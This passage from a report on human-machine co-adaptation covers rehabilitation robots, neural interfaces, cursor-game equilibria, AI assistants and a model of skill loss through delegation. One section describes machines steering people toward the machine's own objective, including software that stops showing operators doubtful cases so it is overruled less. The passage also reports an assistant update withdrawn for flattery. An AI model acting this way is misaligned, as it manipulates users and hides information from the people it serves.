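| Adaptive automation with fixed rules | No | Perhaps | The software takes over whenever thirty pictures are waiting, this year and next |
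| Co-adaptation | Yes | Yes | The software learns what the operator inspects, while the operator learns what they can leave to the software |

Personalisation often turns into co-adaptation without anyone planning it, since people notice that the software has changed and adjust to it.

Researchers have mostly studied adaptation in one direction at a time. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and found mutual adaptation in only seven. Only the AI adapted in eight, only the people adapted in 12, and neither adapted in the other 23. Only 11 works followed people beyond a single episode. The reviewers chose works to cover the range of mechanisms, so these proportions are at best a rough guide to the field.

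### The moving-target problem

When a person and a machine both learn, each can learn something true that the other's learning then makes out of date. Suppose the search software stops marking pictures of orange buoys because an operator never opens them. The operator now finds that nearly every marked picture is worth a look and starts opening all of them, including the occasional buoy that still gets through. The software treats this as a new interest in buoys and marks more of them.

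*The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics*, by Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, describes the problem mathematically. If a learner working alone improves by small steps until it settles, it is guaranteed to have found a solution that no small change would improve. That guarantee fails when there are two learners and each one's goal depends on what the other does.

Learning speed matters for the same reason. Suppose a patient and a robot must together supply 10 units of force, and each supplies 4, leaving them 2 short. If each adds the missing 2, the total rises to 12. Each then takes off 2, the total falls to 8, and they keep swinging between 8 and 12. Correcting the whole error at once would be ideal if only one of them were adjusting, but it is too fast when both are. If each corrects half the error, they reach 10 on the next attempt, and if each corrects a quarter, the error halves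 with every attempt.

One remedy is to make the machine learn much more slowly than the person, so that its behaviour stays almost constant while the person learns. The designer then has to know how fast people learn. Haufe, Kober and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to walk with a wearable robot in 880 simple steps*, followed eight people through three 20-minute sessions with a robot that assisted their walking, because nobody knew how much practice such a device required. They found that it took 880 steps. A machine that tried a new setting every fifty steps would evaluate each one on someone who had not yet got used to it.

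De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, simulated a user and an interface that both learned, and found that the pair did better than a user learning a fixed interface. A machine that learns too slowly loses this advantage. The simulation assumes that both adapt to make control more efficient, but the hardest cases are those in which their goals differ.

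### A small model of effort and help

Robots that help people relearn movements after a stroke show how two sensible learning rules can combine badly. Suppose a patient is practising lifting an arm, which takes a force *d*. The patient supplies an effort *h*, the robot supplies help *r*, and the error *e* is whatever is missing:

e = d − h − r

After each attempt, both sides adjust:

new h = 0.9h + 0.2e

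new r = 0.8r + 0.2e

The numbers are invented. The patient tries harder when the error is large, but also drops a tenth of the previous effort each time, because effort is unpleasant. The robot follows the same kind of rule, but withdraws a fifth of its previous help each time.

The patient's effort, *h*, and the robot's help, *r*, stop changing when the amount added to each equals the amount lost. For the patient, 0.2e = 0.1h, so h = 2e. For the robot, 0.2e = 0.2r, so r = e. Effort, help and the error, *e*, must add up to *d*, so e = d/4. The patient ends up supplying half the force and the robot a quarter, and the arm stays a quarter short.

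A designer might see that remaining error as a fault and build a robot that never withdraws help, so that new r = r + 0.2e. Now r stops changing only when the error is zero. But then the patient has no reason to keep up the effort, which shrinks by a tenth at every attempt while the robot makes up the difference. The system settles only when the robot does everything.

The table follows both robots with *d* set at 100. The patient starts at 67, which is where they would settle without a robot.

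| Attempt | Effort, help and error if the robot withdraws help | Effort, help and error if it never does |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 67, 0, 33 | 67, 0, 33 |
| 10 | 55, 21, 24 | 47, 40, 13 |
| 50 | 50, 25, 25 | 8, 90, 2 |
| Eventually | 50, 25, 25 | 0, 100, 0 |

A therapist who looked only at the error would prefer the second robot at every stage. If the therapist switched it off after attempt 50, the patient would at first supply only 8 of the 100 units. In the model, the large error would then drive effort back up to about 57 units within five attempts. The model therefore describes reduced effort rather than skill decay, but the patient would still have missed most of the practice that the therapy was meant to provide.

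How quickly the robot reduces its help also matters. If it cut its help by 5% at each attempt instead of 20%, it would end up supplying 57% of the force and the patient only 29%.

### Slacking in stroke patients

The original model comes from David Reinkensmeyer, a rehabilitation engineer at the University of California, Irvine, and his colleagues. It starts from the idea that people moving in an unfamiliar environment try to reduce error and effort together. *Computational neurorehabilitation*, a review of such models, expresses this as a cost that people minimise:

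V = αe² + βu²

Here *u* is effort, and α and β are positive weights. A small step that lowers this quantity adds effort in proportion to the error and removes some in proportion to the current effort. This is the patient's rule above, with error weighted twice as heavily as effort. Another review, *Neuromotor recovery from stroke*, calls the model a "greedy optimizer". It is greedy because it uses the last attempt to correct the next one, without taking later attempts into account.

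Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, applied a model of learning to healthy people on a treadmill. A robot pushed on each person's left leg to create a virtual impairment, which they had to learn to overcome. The researchers then used the model to design a training method in which the robot would help only as much as necessary.

The experiment with patients used Pneu-WREX, a robot that supports the arm. Its controller learned what each patient could do and supplied the rest of the force. *Optimizing Compliant Model Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation* reports that people who had had a stroke reduced their own output when they could and let the robot do the work. The researchers then added a term that made the robot's force decay whenever errors were small, and the patients took a more active part. The two robots in the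 table differ in the same way.

The researchers called this behaviour slacking. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, an account by one of them, defines it as a slow, automatic reduction in effort when movement errors are small, so a patient can slack while sincerely trying to recover.

A different group found something similar in walking. In *Patient-cooperative control increases active participation of individuals with SCI* (Duschau-Wicke, Caprez and Riener, 2010), eleven people with incomplete spinal cord injuries used a walking robot in four modes during one session. They participated more actively when the robot cooperated with their movements than when it imposed its own.

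It is less certain how much slacking harms recovery. Casadio and Sanguineti fitted a model of this kind to data from a clinical study of robot therapy, and *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* reports that patients whose data implied more slacking made smaller gains. But patients with worse injuries may both slack more and recover less, which would produce the same correlation. The account of hand robots also mentions two clinical trials in which robot therapy did clearly worse than the alternative. In one, an early walking robot did nothing to prevent slacking, and in the other, the robot moved the wrists of passive patients. These trials suggest that slacking harms recovery, but they are only the two that one researcher knew of, and other differences between the treatments could explain the results.

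The model does not fit every task. *Physically interacting humans regulate muscle coactivation to improve visuo-haptic perception* tested a rule of the same form on people who tracked a target while physically connected to a partner. The best-fitting version, in which effort decayed by 6% per trial, wrongly predicted that people would stiffen their muscles more when their tracking was worse. A trade-off between error and effort explains much about repeated movements with a helpful robot, but people also respond to what they can learn from a partner.

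### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

In the slacking model, the patient reacts to the last error and never considers what the robot will do next. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on others' decisions, can also describe patients who do. It gives each side a cost, a number that depends on both sides' actions, and looks for points where the two sides would stop changing their actions if each were trying to lower its own cost.

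At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can lower its own cost by changing only its own action. If the patient's cost is 2e² + h² and the robot's is e² + r², the resting point in the first robot's column is a Nash equilibrium. The patient's cost is lowest at 50 when the robot supplies 25, and the robot's cost is lowest at 25 when the patient supplies 50.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses an action knowing how the follower will respond, and the follower then makes its best response. Suppose the robot reacts at once, always making up half of what the patient leaves undone. A patient who has learned this knows that easing off by 2 units adds only 1 unit of error. The patient's best choice is then 33 units of effort, which results in 33 units of help from the robot and 33 of error. The patient's cost falls from 3,750 to 3,333, while the robot's rises from 1,250 to 2,222.

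The same patient and robot, with the same cost functions, can settle into different equilibria depending on how fast the robot responds and whether the patient has learned to expect its response. Identifying an equilibrium does not explain how the partners reach it. *Incomplete information about the partner affects the development of collaborative strategies*, a study of people moving together, points out that partners must first learn about the task and each other over many repetitions.

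### Three ways for a machine to learn

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested whether people end up at such points. They recruited 20 people online for each of three experiments. Each person moved a cursor left or right, from −1 to +1, and tried to keep an on-screen bar as short as possible. The bar showed the person's cost, which depended on their cursor position *h* and on a number *m* that the machine set and the person could not see.

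The machine had a different cost:

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

This is lowest when both numbers are zero. The person's cost was lowest at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, so the two sides' interests were neither the same nor opposed. The table shows where, in theory, the pair will settle with each of four kinds of machine, and the costs calculated from the formulas.

| What the machine does | Person's position | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
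|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps *m* fixed at its Nash value | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Responds at once to every movement | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Estimates how the person responds and allows for it | 0.28 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Tries out response rules and keeps what lowers its own cost | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine repeatedly took a step that lowered its own cost, at one of seven speeds. At the slowest speed, the machine did not move, and people settled near the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest, it copied their position immediately, and people settled near the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader. As the speed increased between these extremes, people's positions shifted gradually from the first equilibrium to the second.

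This result counts against the simplest version of the slacking model. If the robot in that model both added and withdrew help at half the speed, the pair would take longer to settle but would end up in the same place. Chasnov and colleagues point out that the same would be true in their game if people simply adjusted their actions step by step to reduce their own cost, treating the machine as fixed. People must have been learning how the machine reacted, though nobody had told them what it was doing.

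In the second experiment, the machine followed a rule that set *m* according to the person's position. It ran two trials with slightly different versions of the rule, measured how far the person moved in response, and used the result to calculate its best rule. After ten rounds, the way people responded was close to the prediction. Their positions had moved toward the predicted point but still fell significantly short of it (p = 0.02), so the claim of convergence in the paper's title is too strong here. The change also improved the person's outcome and worsened the machine's.

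The third machine set *m* to a multiple of the person's position, without modelling the person. It tried two slightly different multiples in consecutive trials and moved towards the one that gave it the lower cost. The person's best position is 0.2 when the multiple is 1, and exactly 0, where the machine's own cost is lowest, when the multiple is 5/11. Over ten rounds the machine moved towards 5/11, and the people moved towards 0 by responding sensibly at every step to the bar in front of them.

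By the end, neither the positions nor the machine's cost differed significantly from the machine's ideal (p = 0.06 and 0.07). This is weak evidence that they had reached it, because a small study can easily miss a difference. The third experiment may also have included fewer people than the 20 reported. In tests of this kind, *t* equals the effect size multiplied by the square root of the number of people, and the published values imply about nine people.

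The repeated experiments are more convincing. Chasnov and colleagues gave the machine nine different targets in turn, and people's positions shifted to each one. The results also held when the machine started from a different rule and when the cost functions had a different mathematical form.

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extended the first experiment to cursors that moved in two dimensions, with 30 people per version. Machines that adapted slowly again led people towards the Nash equilibrium, and machines that adapted quickly led them towards the Stackelberg equilibrium. One version replaced the single cost with a small map of the costs around the cursor, calculated as if the machine would stay put, which moved people back towards Nash. The outcome therefore depends on what people can see as well as on how the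 machine learns. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden worked on both studies, so this is not an independent replication.

### Moving people towards the machine's objective

The third experiment shows that a machine can steer people toward a target it has been given without deceiving them, blocking any of their choices or having information about what they want. It only needs to adjust its behavior by trial and error to better meet its own objective. Suppose the search software learns to reduce how often operators overrule it. It might start marking only obvious boats, because operators overrule it less when the doubtful ones never reach them. Each operator would still be judging the marked pictures sensibly, and nobody would have decided to hide the others.

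The size of the harm depends on how far the two objectives conflict. At the machine's ideal point, the person's cost was 20% higher than with a machine that simply responded at once, but a third lower than with a machine that never moved. A better-informed machine can also help people, as the second one did by accident.

Designers can use the same influence on purpose. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models people who begin with a wrong idea of what a robot can do and revise it as they work together. A robot with such a model can choose when to demonstrate its abilities. Designers could likewise include the patient's lack of effort among the things a therapy robot is programmed to minimise, which would favour letting go.

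These games were extremely simple, though, which made steering easier. Each person controlled one number and had one goal, and a bar on the screen continuously showed how well they were doing. They could not see what the machine was doing, ask about it or turn it off, and they had little reason to care about the bar. An operator in a rescue service has several goals, often learns only weeks later whether a decision was right, and can complain to a manager if information seems to be hidden from them. Isa and colleagues acknowledge that people's real goals may not be observable and that real choices have many more dimensions. They did simulate a game in which the person controlled 64 numbers and the machine 128, and it shifted between the same two equilibria. But the simulated person followed a rule they had chosen because it reproduced their earlier results.

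Work with a physical robot suggests that the approach extends beyond cursors. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, ten people tracked a target while a robot estimated from their movements how much weight they gave to accuracy. The estimate levelled off within about 15 seconds when they tracked actively and dropped quickly when they became passive. The researchers call the points where the interaction settles "apparent" Nash equilibria, because they depend on the robot having a correct model of the person.

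The simple setup also limited the machines. The third one adjusted a single number over 20 trials of 20 seconds with each person, whereas a commercial assistant can compare thousands of variations across millions of users. People could in principle protect themselves by working out how the machine was learning and choosing their actions to influence it. Chasnov and colleagues saw no sign that their participants did this, and the bar participants saw showed only the present cost, which gave them little information about how the machine was learning.

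## Co-adaptation in neural interfaces, robots and AI assistants

In the cursor games, the machine's learning speed affected the behavior people settled into. Outside the laboratory, people and machines can learn at very different speeds. A neural interface can recalculate how it reads its user every few seconds, while the user's brain may need days to master the interface. A person and a robot carrying a table together can each change plans within a minute. An AI assistant can store a user's preference immediately, but its maker retrains the underlying model much less often, and people's working habits also change slowly.

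### What a decoder does

A neural interface reads signals from the brain or muscles. Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, defines the interface's decoder as the mapping from those signals to commands for a device. A simple decoder might multiply the activity of one muscle by 0.5 to get the speed of a cursor.

Suppose a beginner wants the cursor to move at a speed of 10 but produces only 16 units of activity, which the decoder multiplies by 0.5 to give a speed of 8. If the decoder raises its multiplier to 0.625, the same activity gives the right speed. Updating the decoder can give people usable control early on, when they would otherwise fail repeatedly. But if the beginner also corrects for the slow cursor by producing 20 units, it moves at 12.5. This is the same kind of overshoot as when the patient and the robot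 each made up the whole shortfall. If the decoder moved only a tenth of the way to the new multiplier, the speed would be 10.25.

Some updating is hard to avoid because the recorded signals drift over time. *Closed-Loop Neuroprosthetics*, a 2026 review, describes continuous recalibration as essential for everyday use.

Constant decoder updates could keep users from developing the stable control seen in experiments with fixed decoders. In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control* (Ganguly and Carmena, 2009), monkeys moved a cursor using the same brain cells and the same decoder for days. They developed a stable pattern of brain activity for controlling the cursor and could recall it readily. Small changes to the decoder or the set of cells reversibly disrupted their control. The monkeys could also learn a second pattern without losing the first.

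People can also learn to use a fixed decoder. In *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* (2022), users' brain signals became easier to tell apart when the decoder, the program that classified them, stayed the same, even if it used a biologically unnatural rule. Their brain activity did not adapt in this way when the decoder constantly refitted itself to their current signals. Constant refitting may have left users little to learn, much as a therapy robot that never reduces its help gives a patient little reason to try.

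Orsborn, Moorman and colleagues (2014), in *Closed-Loop Decoder Adaptation Shapes Neural Plasticity for Skillful Neuroprosthetic Control*, found that decoder updates that solve a particular problem need not prevent learning. The researchers updated the decoder to give monkeys better control at the start and to compensate for changes in the recorded brain cells. The monkeys still improved and retained their skill. They could also control the cursor while moving their arms, although the two tasks use related brain circuits and might have interfered with each other.

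Adaptive decoders may change what the brain learns. *Assistive sensory-motor perturbations influence learned neural representations* studied monkeys using decoders that were adjusted over days to improve or maintain the monkeys' performance. Information about the task became concentrated in fewer brain cells, which did not happen with fixed decoders. This could be an efficient solution, or it could make control more fragile if the electrodes lose contact with those cells.

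### Muscle interfaces

Madduri and colleagues studied co-adaptation in a muscle-controlled interface. Fourteen people used electrical signals from their arm muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target, while the decoder adapted to them. The researchers used game theory to predict where each person and decoder would settle, and found that changing the decoder's settings changed how people behaved. Orsborn, who worked on the study, told the University of Washington's electrical engineering department that the design of such interfaces had previously been "always ad hoc".

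The decoder's learning speed is one of the main design choices. *Co adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans*, an article in the magazine of the telecoms company Orange, reports that recalibrating a decoder too quickly worsens its performance and hinders the user's learning. This agrees with the EEG results. However, a decoder that never changed would eventually fail as the signals drifted. The best speed probably depends on how fast the signals drift and how much the user still has to learn.

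### Two pilots training for a race

The best-known evidence from long-term users comes from the 2016 Cybathlon, an international competition for people who use assistive technology. In its brain-controlled race, players speed up a character on a screen by sending the right command on each coloured section of track. A player with perfect control would finish in 54 seconds, one who sent no commands in 162 seconds, and one who sent only wrong commands in 240 seconds.

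In *The Cybathlon BCI race*, Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues (2018) trained two men with tetraplegia for several months. The men imagined moving their hands or feet, and an EEG decoder distinguished the two kinds of imagined movement. The researchers recalibrated the decoder only twice for each man. They trained new versions after every session but discarded most of them because the new versions performed no better.

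| | Pilot 1 | Pilot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average race time, first four sessions | 139 s | 146 s |
| Average race time, last four sessions | 117 s | 118 s |
| Correct commands, first four sessions | 54% | 82% |
| Correct commands, last four sessions | 94% | 97% |
| Competition qualifier | 90 s | 123 s |
| Competition final | 190 s | 125 s |

Better decoders or a change to the controls could explain some of this improvement. Pilot 1 at first triggered one of the game's actions by sending nothing for a while. Partly at the pilots' suggestion, the researchers replaced this with a combination of two commands, which cut his typical time on the sections that needed that action from 12.4 seconds to 5.1. But both pilots' brain signals kept getting easier to tell apart after the last recalibration, when the decoder was no longer changing, which is good evidence that the pilots themselves were learning.

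Perdikis and colleagues go further and credit their victory to mutual learning. They had no control group, so they compared themselves with the rival teams. Only six of the ten teams that received their questionnaire replied, and the teams' pilots and equipment differed in many ways. The researchers also acknowledge that recalibrating twice in several months counts as mutual learning only in a broad sense.

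Pilot 2 won the gold medal. Pilot 1 set the competition record in the qualifier, then finished the final 28 seconds slower than if he had sent no commands. His brain signals for imagined hand movements had disappeared, so he temporarily lost control even though the decoder was the same. Later reports also follow single pilots. *Competing at the Cybathlon championship for people with disabilities* (Korik, McCreadie and colleagues, 2022) describes one who was trained intermittently over ten years. Such studies can show what is possible over a long period, but not how often such training works.

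### Whether the skill survives a new decoder

Each pilot's decoder used a set of signals, each defined by a position on the scalp and a frequency. Pilot 2's second decoder used eight signals, only two of which had been in his first. Many of the other six were at the same positions as signals in the first decoder and at neighbouring frequencies, and he was still imagining the same movements. He improved despite the change, probably because the researchers had fitted the new decoder to signals he could already produce.

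An unfamiliar decoder is harder to use, as Ganguly and Carmena found in monkeys, but users can often adapt. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, a 2023 review, reports that the brain can compensate within tens to hundreds of attempts when researchers rotate a decoder's mapping so that the usual brain activity sends the cursor in the wrong direction.

A user therefore learns both to produce clear signals and to steer with a particular decoder. The first skill should help with most decoders that read the same signals, but the second may need relearning. A test on the first day with a new decoder measures both skills together, so it can make the loss of skill look larger and more permanent than it is.

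### A robot that guides or gives way

People working with a robot may have to change their plan rather than their brain signals. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Collaborative Tasks* (2017), Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa considered a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The pair can rotate the table in either direction, but the robot calculates that one works better. If the person starts turning it in the other direction, the robot has to decide whether to persist or yield.

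The model describes each person by their adaptability, α, the probability that they will switch to the robot's plan after the two have followed different plans. It assumes that people base this decision on only the last few moves. The robot starts with a range of possible values for α and updates their probabilities each time the person keeps to their own plan or switches. It estimates only how willing the person is to change, unlike controllers that estimate trust.

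For example, suppose half of people have an α of 0.75 and the other half 0.1. The robot's plan is worth 5 points more than the person's, and each failed attempt to persuade them costs 2. The first attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.425, so its expected gain is:

0.425 × 5 − 0.575 × 2 = 0.98

If the person resists the robot's first attempt, the probability that they are the more adaptable type falls from 50% to 22%. A second attempt would then have only a 24% chance of success and an expected loss of 0.31 points, so the robot should persist once and then give way.

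Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model online with 69 people, comparing a mutually adapting robot with one that never gave way and one that learned and followed the person's preference. With the mutually adapting robot, 57% of people switched to the better plan, compared with 26% with the robot that followed their preference (p = 0.036). Participants also rated the mutually adapting robot as more trustworthy than the one that never gave way.

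In another experiment published that year, people used a joystick to direct a robot arm towards one of two objects. Teams again performed better with the mutually adapting robot than with one that strictly followed the person, and people's trust remained high. Nikolaidis's group later found that telling people what to do worked better than explaining the robot's reasons, because many participants doubted the explanations.

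These experiments lasted minutes, and the model treats adaptability as a fixed trait, but someone who gives way ten times may tire of it or stop suggesting plans. The benefit also depends on the robot being right about which plan is better. If it is wrong, the most adaptable people will suffer most, because the robot keeps guiding them.

### How assistants and their users change

An AI assistant can adapt to a user through memory, by storing notes about them and consulting those notes in later conversations. It can also learn from the user's edits by comparing its draft with the version they keep. Both methods can personalise the assistant for one user without changing the underlying model. Developers can also use preference feedback, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers, to train the model itself, which can change how it responds to all users.

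In the coastal search, an assistant might draft the operator's reports. The operator always deletes the paragraph about the weather, so the assistant stops writing one. The operator then gets used to shorter drafts and no longer checks whether the weather affected the search. Each has adapted sensibly to the other, but a report may now leave out the weather when it did matter.

Preference feedback can go wrong on a much larger scale. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept such behaviour in check. Users rated the answers they liked, but their combined ratings contributed to a change they had not asked for.

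People adapt their prompts to the model they are using. In a 2024 experiment, Jahani and colleagues asked about 1,900 people to reproduce a picture with either an older or a newer image generator. People did better with the newer one, and about half of the improvement came from changes in how they wrote their prompts. They were not told which model they had, so they must have adjusted to the results they saw. A good prompt may therefore work partly because its writer adapted it to a particular model.

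### Bias that grows in a loop

Judgement can change as well. Glickman and Sharot tested this with 1,401 people in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, December 2024). In one task, people briefly saw sets of twelve faces and decided whether each set looked more happy or more sad. The sets were balanced overall, but the first group of participants judged 53% of them more sad.

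The researchers trained an AI model on those answers, and it called 65% of the sets sad. It had exaggerated a small bias because leaning towards "sad" was an easy way to match noisy answers. A new group then judged the faces, saw the model's answers and could change their own. The share of sets they called sad rose from about 50% to about 56%, even in the judgements they made before seeing the model's answer.

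People changed their minds far more often when they disagreed with the AI than when they disagreed with another person. They also underestimated how much the AI influenced them. In a different task, an accurate algorithm improved people's judgement, so this influence can help as well as harm.

The new group started 15 points from the model's position and moved about 6 points towards it. A bias of 3 points in the first group therefore led to one of about 6 points in the second. If a company trained its next model on the second group's answers, the bias might grow again. Glickman and Sharot measured both parts of a co-adaptive loop, but they followed it around only once and used different people at the start and end. Their model also did not keep learning from the people it influenced.

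### What long-term studies have measured

Few studies have let users and AI assistants adapt to each other. Moghaddam and Alipour's review includes seven works on mutual adaptation, but at least one is mainly a theory of how whole populations and AI systems change each other. In another, groups and an AI mediator revised their positions over several rounds. Others concern robots or ways for people and machines to teach each other. The works are too varied to show how an ordinary user and a personalised assistant change over a year.

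Moghaddam and Alipour point out that most of the studies they review cover a single episode, so they cannot detect lost skills or people's judgements becoming more alike. They also cite evidence that repeated exposure to AI advice can erode the distinctive knowledge that made a person useful alongside the machine.

The proposed studies would follow the same person and AI over repeated episodes and compare each result with what the better of the two achieved alone. This would show whether the pair was improving. Researchers would also have to pair the person with a different AI to find out whether the person had improved in general or only with the original partner.

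### Skill or dependency

Suppose two search operators each find 60% of boats by hand in January. Over the year, the first uses software that learns from that operator's choices, and the second uses a version that never changes. In December, both also try a standard copy of the software, which is already familiar to the second operator.

| | Operator with adapted software | Colleague with fixed software |
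|---|---|---|
| With their usual software | 85% | 75% |
| With the standard copy, first day | 62% | 75% |
| With the standard copy, after two weeks | 74% | 75% |
| By hand | 60% | 60% |

The operator with adapted software has acquired a skill that works best with that software, along with habits that briefly interfere with using other software. Their fall from 85% to 62% on the first day looks like dependence, but they are as good by hand as they were in January and as good as their colleague. After two weeks, they have almost caught up on the standard copy.

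If they instead found 45% by hand and were still at 62% with the standard copy after two weeks, there would be a loss of ability that the same 85% would not reveal. This would be dependency, meaning reliance that has reduced a person's ability to do the task without the machine.

The colleague should also try the adapted software. If they immediately found 84% of boats, the software itself would have improved, and the operator's learning would explain very little of the gain. If they found only 65%, the gain would depend on the original operator and the adapted software working together.

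A machine's performance can also depend on having a familiar partner. In 2019 Carroll and colleagues trained AI agents to play a cooperative cooking game with copies of themselves. The agents scored highly together but much worse with people, because they had never learned to cooperate with partners in general. Similarly, a person who has only worked with one AI assistant may not have learned to work with others.

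Some philosophers would object to judging people's true ability by how they work without the machine. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite accounts of extended cognition, which hold that a tool can become part of how a person thinks. The objection is strongest for the Cybathlon pilots, who could not control the race at all without a decoder. The decoder gave them an ability without taking one away, so they are not dependent in the same sense as an operator who can no longer search by hand.

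Even a real skill can be insecure if it works with only one partner. A violinist who plays best on one violin can usually keep it, but a company can change or withdraw an AI assistant without asking the people who have learned to work with it. The operator in the table would then need two weeks to recover. That delay would be a nuisance in an office, but it could lead to deaths in a rescue service with no one else on duty.

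## How reliance and skill loss can reinforce each other

Heavy reliance on a machine becomes dependency only if it makes the person worse at the task unaided than they would have been with less reliance. A beginner who never learned to search because the software always did it is therefore dependent too, even though they haven't lost any skill.

### Telling dependency from heavy use

A machine's share of the work is not enough to identify dependency. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a "dependency ratio", which divides the machine's performance alone by the performance of the person and machine together. If the search software finds 80% of boats alone and 85% with the operator's help, the ratio is 0.94, which they class as dominated by AI. The ratio only measures how little the operator adds. An operator who can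 still find 60% of boats by hand, as they could before the software arrived, is not dependent on the software.

Di Santi and Florida's other main measure, the change in a person's unaided performance over time, comes closer. Researchers would find it by switching the AI off for regular tests. An operator whose score falls from 60% to 54% in a year has a drift of −6 points a year. Like any test of lost skill, this measure needs a comparison group. So far they have tried their measures only in a computer simulation.

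People can also rely completely on a machine for one purpose and keep the skill by practising it for another. Someone who drives to work every day but hikes at weekends can still walk to work.

### The steps of the loop

Dependency can reinforce itself if losing skill leads people to rely on the machine more. The argument has four steps:

1. People who delegate more of a task practise it less.
2. With less practice, their skill falls.
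3. As their skill falls, the machine looks better in comparison.
4. They therefore delegate more, and the cycle repeats.

The first step is almost true by definition when the machine does the whole task. It may not hold when people keep checking the machine's work, as the students in Manzey's study did with automated diagnoses.

Good evidence supports the second step when people stop using a skill for months, as the pilots in the 1971 study did. The evidence on AI assistants is less consistent. In the school mathematics trial, students with a chatbot later did worse in an exam, but Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues report that this result is sensitive to how the analysis allows for the small number of groups in the trial.

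The third step is mostly an assumption, because people may not notice that their own work has got worse. The fourth step has some support from Lee's experiments on trust and self-confidence, but those experiments also imply that someone who stays confident as their skill falls has no new reason to delegate. None of the studies described so far followed the same people through all four steps.

Even if every step holds, reliance may level off, depending on how strongly each step affects the next. Suppose an operator delegates 10% more of their searches, and the resulting loss of skill leads them to delegate another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total increase would never exceed 20%. If each increase were instead larger than the last, the operator would end up delegating everything.

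### A model with two variables

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, turned this argument into a mathematical model. It follows a person's skill, *s*, and the share of tasks they delegate, *p*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI has a fixed skill, *a*, on the same scale. In slightly simplified notation, the two equations are:

rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − d·p·s]

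rate of change of p = k·p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

- (1 − p)(1 − s) is learning. It is the share of tasks the person does alone, multiplied by how far their skill is from perfect, because the model assumes that people learn from their errors.
- d·p·s is decay. It grows with the share of tasks delegated and with the amount of skill there is to lose, and *d* sets its strength.
- (1 − s)² and (1 − a)² are the average errors of the person and the AI. Delegation grows when the person's error is larger and shrinks when it is smaller.
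- *k* sets how quickly people change how much they delegate.
- s(1 − s) and p(1 − p) slow the changes near 0 and 1, which keeps both variables within their limits. Huang and Vishnoi chose this form for that purpose and do not claim that human learning follows it exactly.

Suppose first that a manager fixes delegation at 0.3 and that the decay strength, *d*, is 2. Skill stops changing when learning equals decay, so 0.7 × (1 − s) = 0.6 × s, which gives a skill of about 0.54. Everyone who starts with a skill between 0 and 1 ends up there. If delegation is fixed at 0.4, they all end up at about 0.43. Delegation therefore lowers skill even without a feedback loop, but starting with low skill has no lasting effect.

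When people can change how much they delegate, in the long run they either reach full skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and have no skill left. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each outcome.

The boundary passes through a saddle point, where neither skill nor delegation changes. The system could in theory stay there, but the slightest push to either side of the boundary would move it further away. At this point, skill equals the AI's skill, *a*, and delegation is (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* + *d*·*a*). With *a* at 0.5 and *d* still at 2, the saddle point is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation of 1/3.

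Two operators who both start with a skill of 0.5 can therefore diverge, with one gaining skill and the other losing it. The first delegates 30% of searches, so the learning term is 0.35 and the decay term is 0.30. This operator's skill rises above the AI's, which leads them to delegate less and improve further. The second delegates 40%, which makes the learning term 0.30 and the decay term 0.40, so their skill falls and they delegate more. If a manager had held each operator's delegation at its initial rate, their skill levels would have finished only 11 points apart.

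The boundary rises with skill, so a level of delegation that is safe for an expert can push a beginner into the low-skill region. An expert who delegates heavily enough can also end up there.

### Why better AI can enlarge the low-skill region

If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the saddle point moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation of 1/9. The first operator, who still starts with a skill of 0.5 and delegates 30% of searches, is now on the other side of the boundary, so the outcome is reversed. The AI makes much smaller errors than they do, so they start delegating more. Once they delegate more than a third of searches, they no longer get enough practice to keep their skill at 0.5.

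A person who is worse than the AI can reach the high-skill outcome only if they overtake it before delegation takes away too much of their practice. A better AI is harder to overtake, and the person delegates more to it in the meantime. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in their model, improving the AI never moves the boundary in the person's favour.

Delegation can also look like a success for some time. Someone with a skill of 0.4 who delegates 30% of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5 starts with an average error of 0.33, compared with 0.36 if they worked alone. In the long run they delegate everything and their error settles at 0.25, whereas without the AI it would have approached zero.

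That last comparison assumes that practice eventually makes everyone perfect. If a person's skill could never exceed 0.7, relying on an AI with a skill of 0.8 would produce better work than they ever could alone, even after they had lost all their skill. The low-skill outcome also harms the work less when the AI is better. With an AI skill of 0.8, the long-run error is 0.04. So a better AI makes skill loss more likely but less noticeable while the AI is working.

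### What the variants can test

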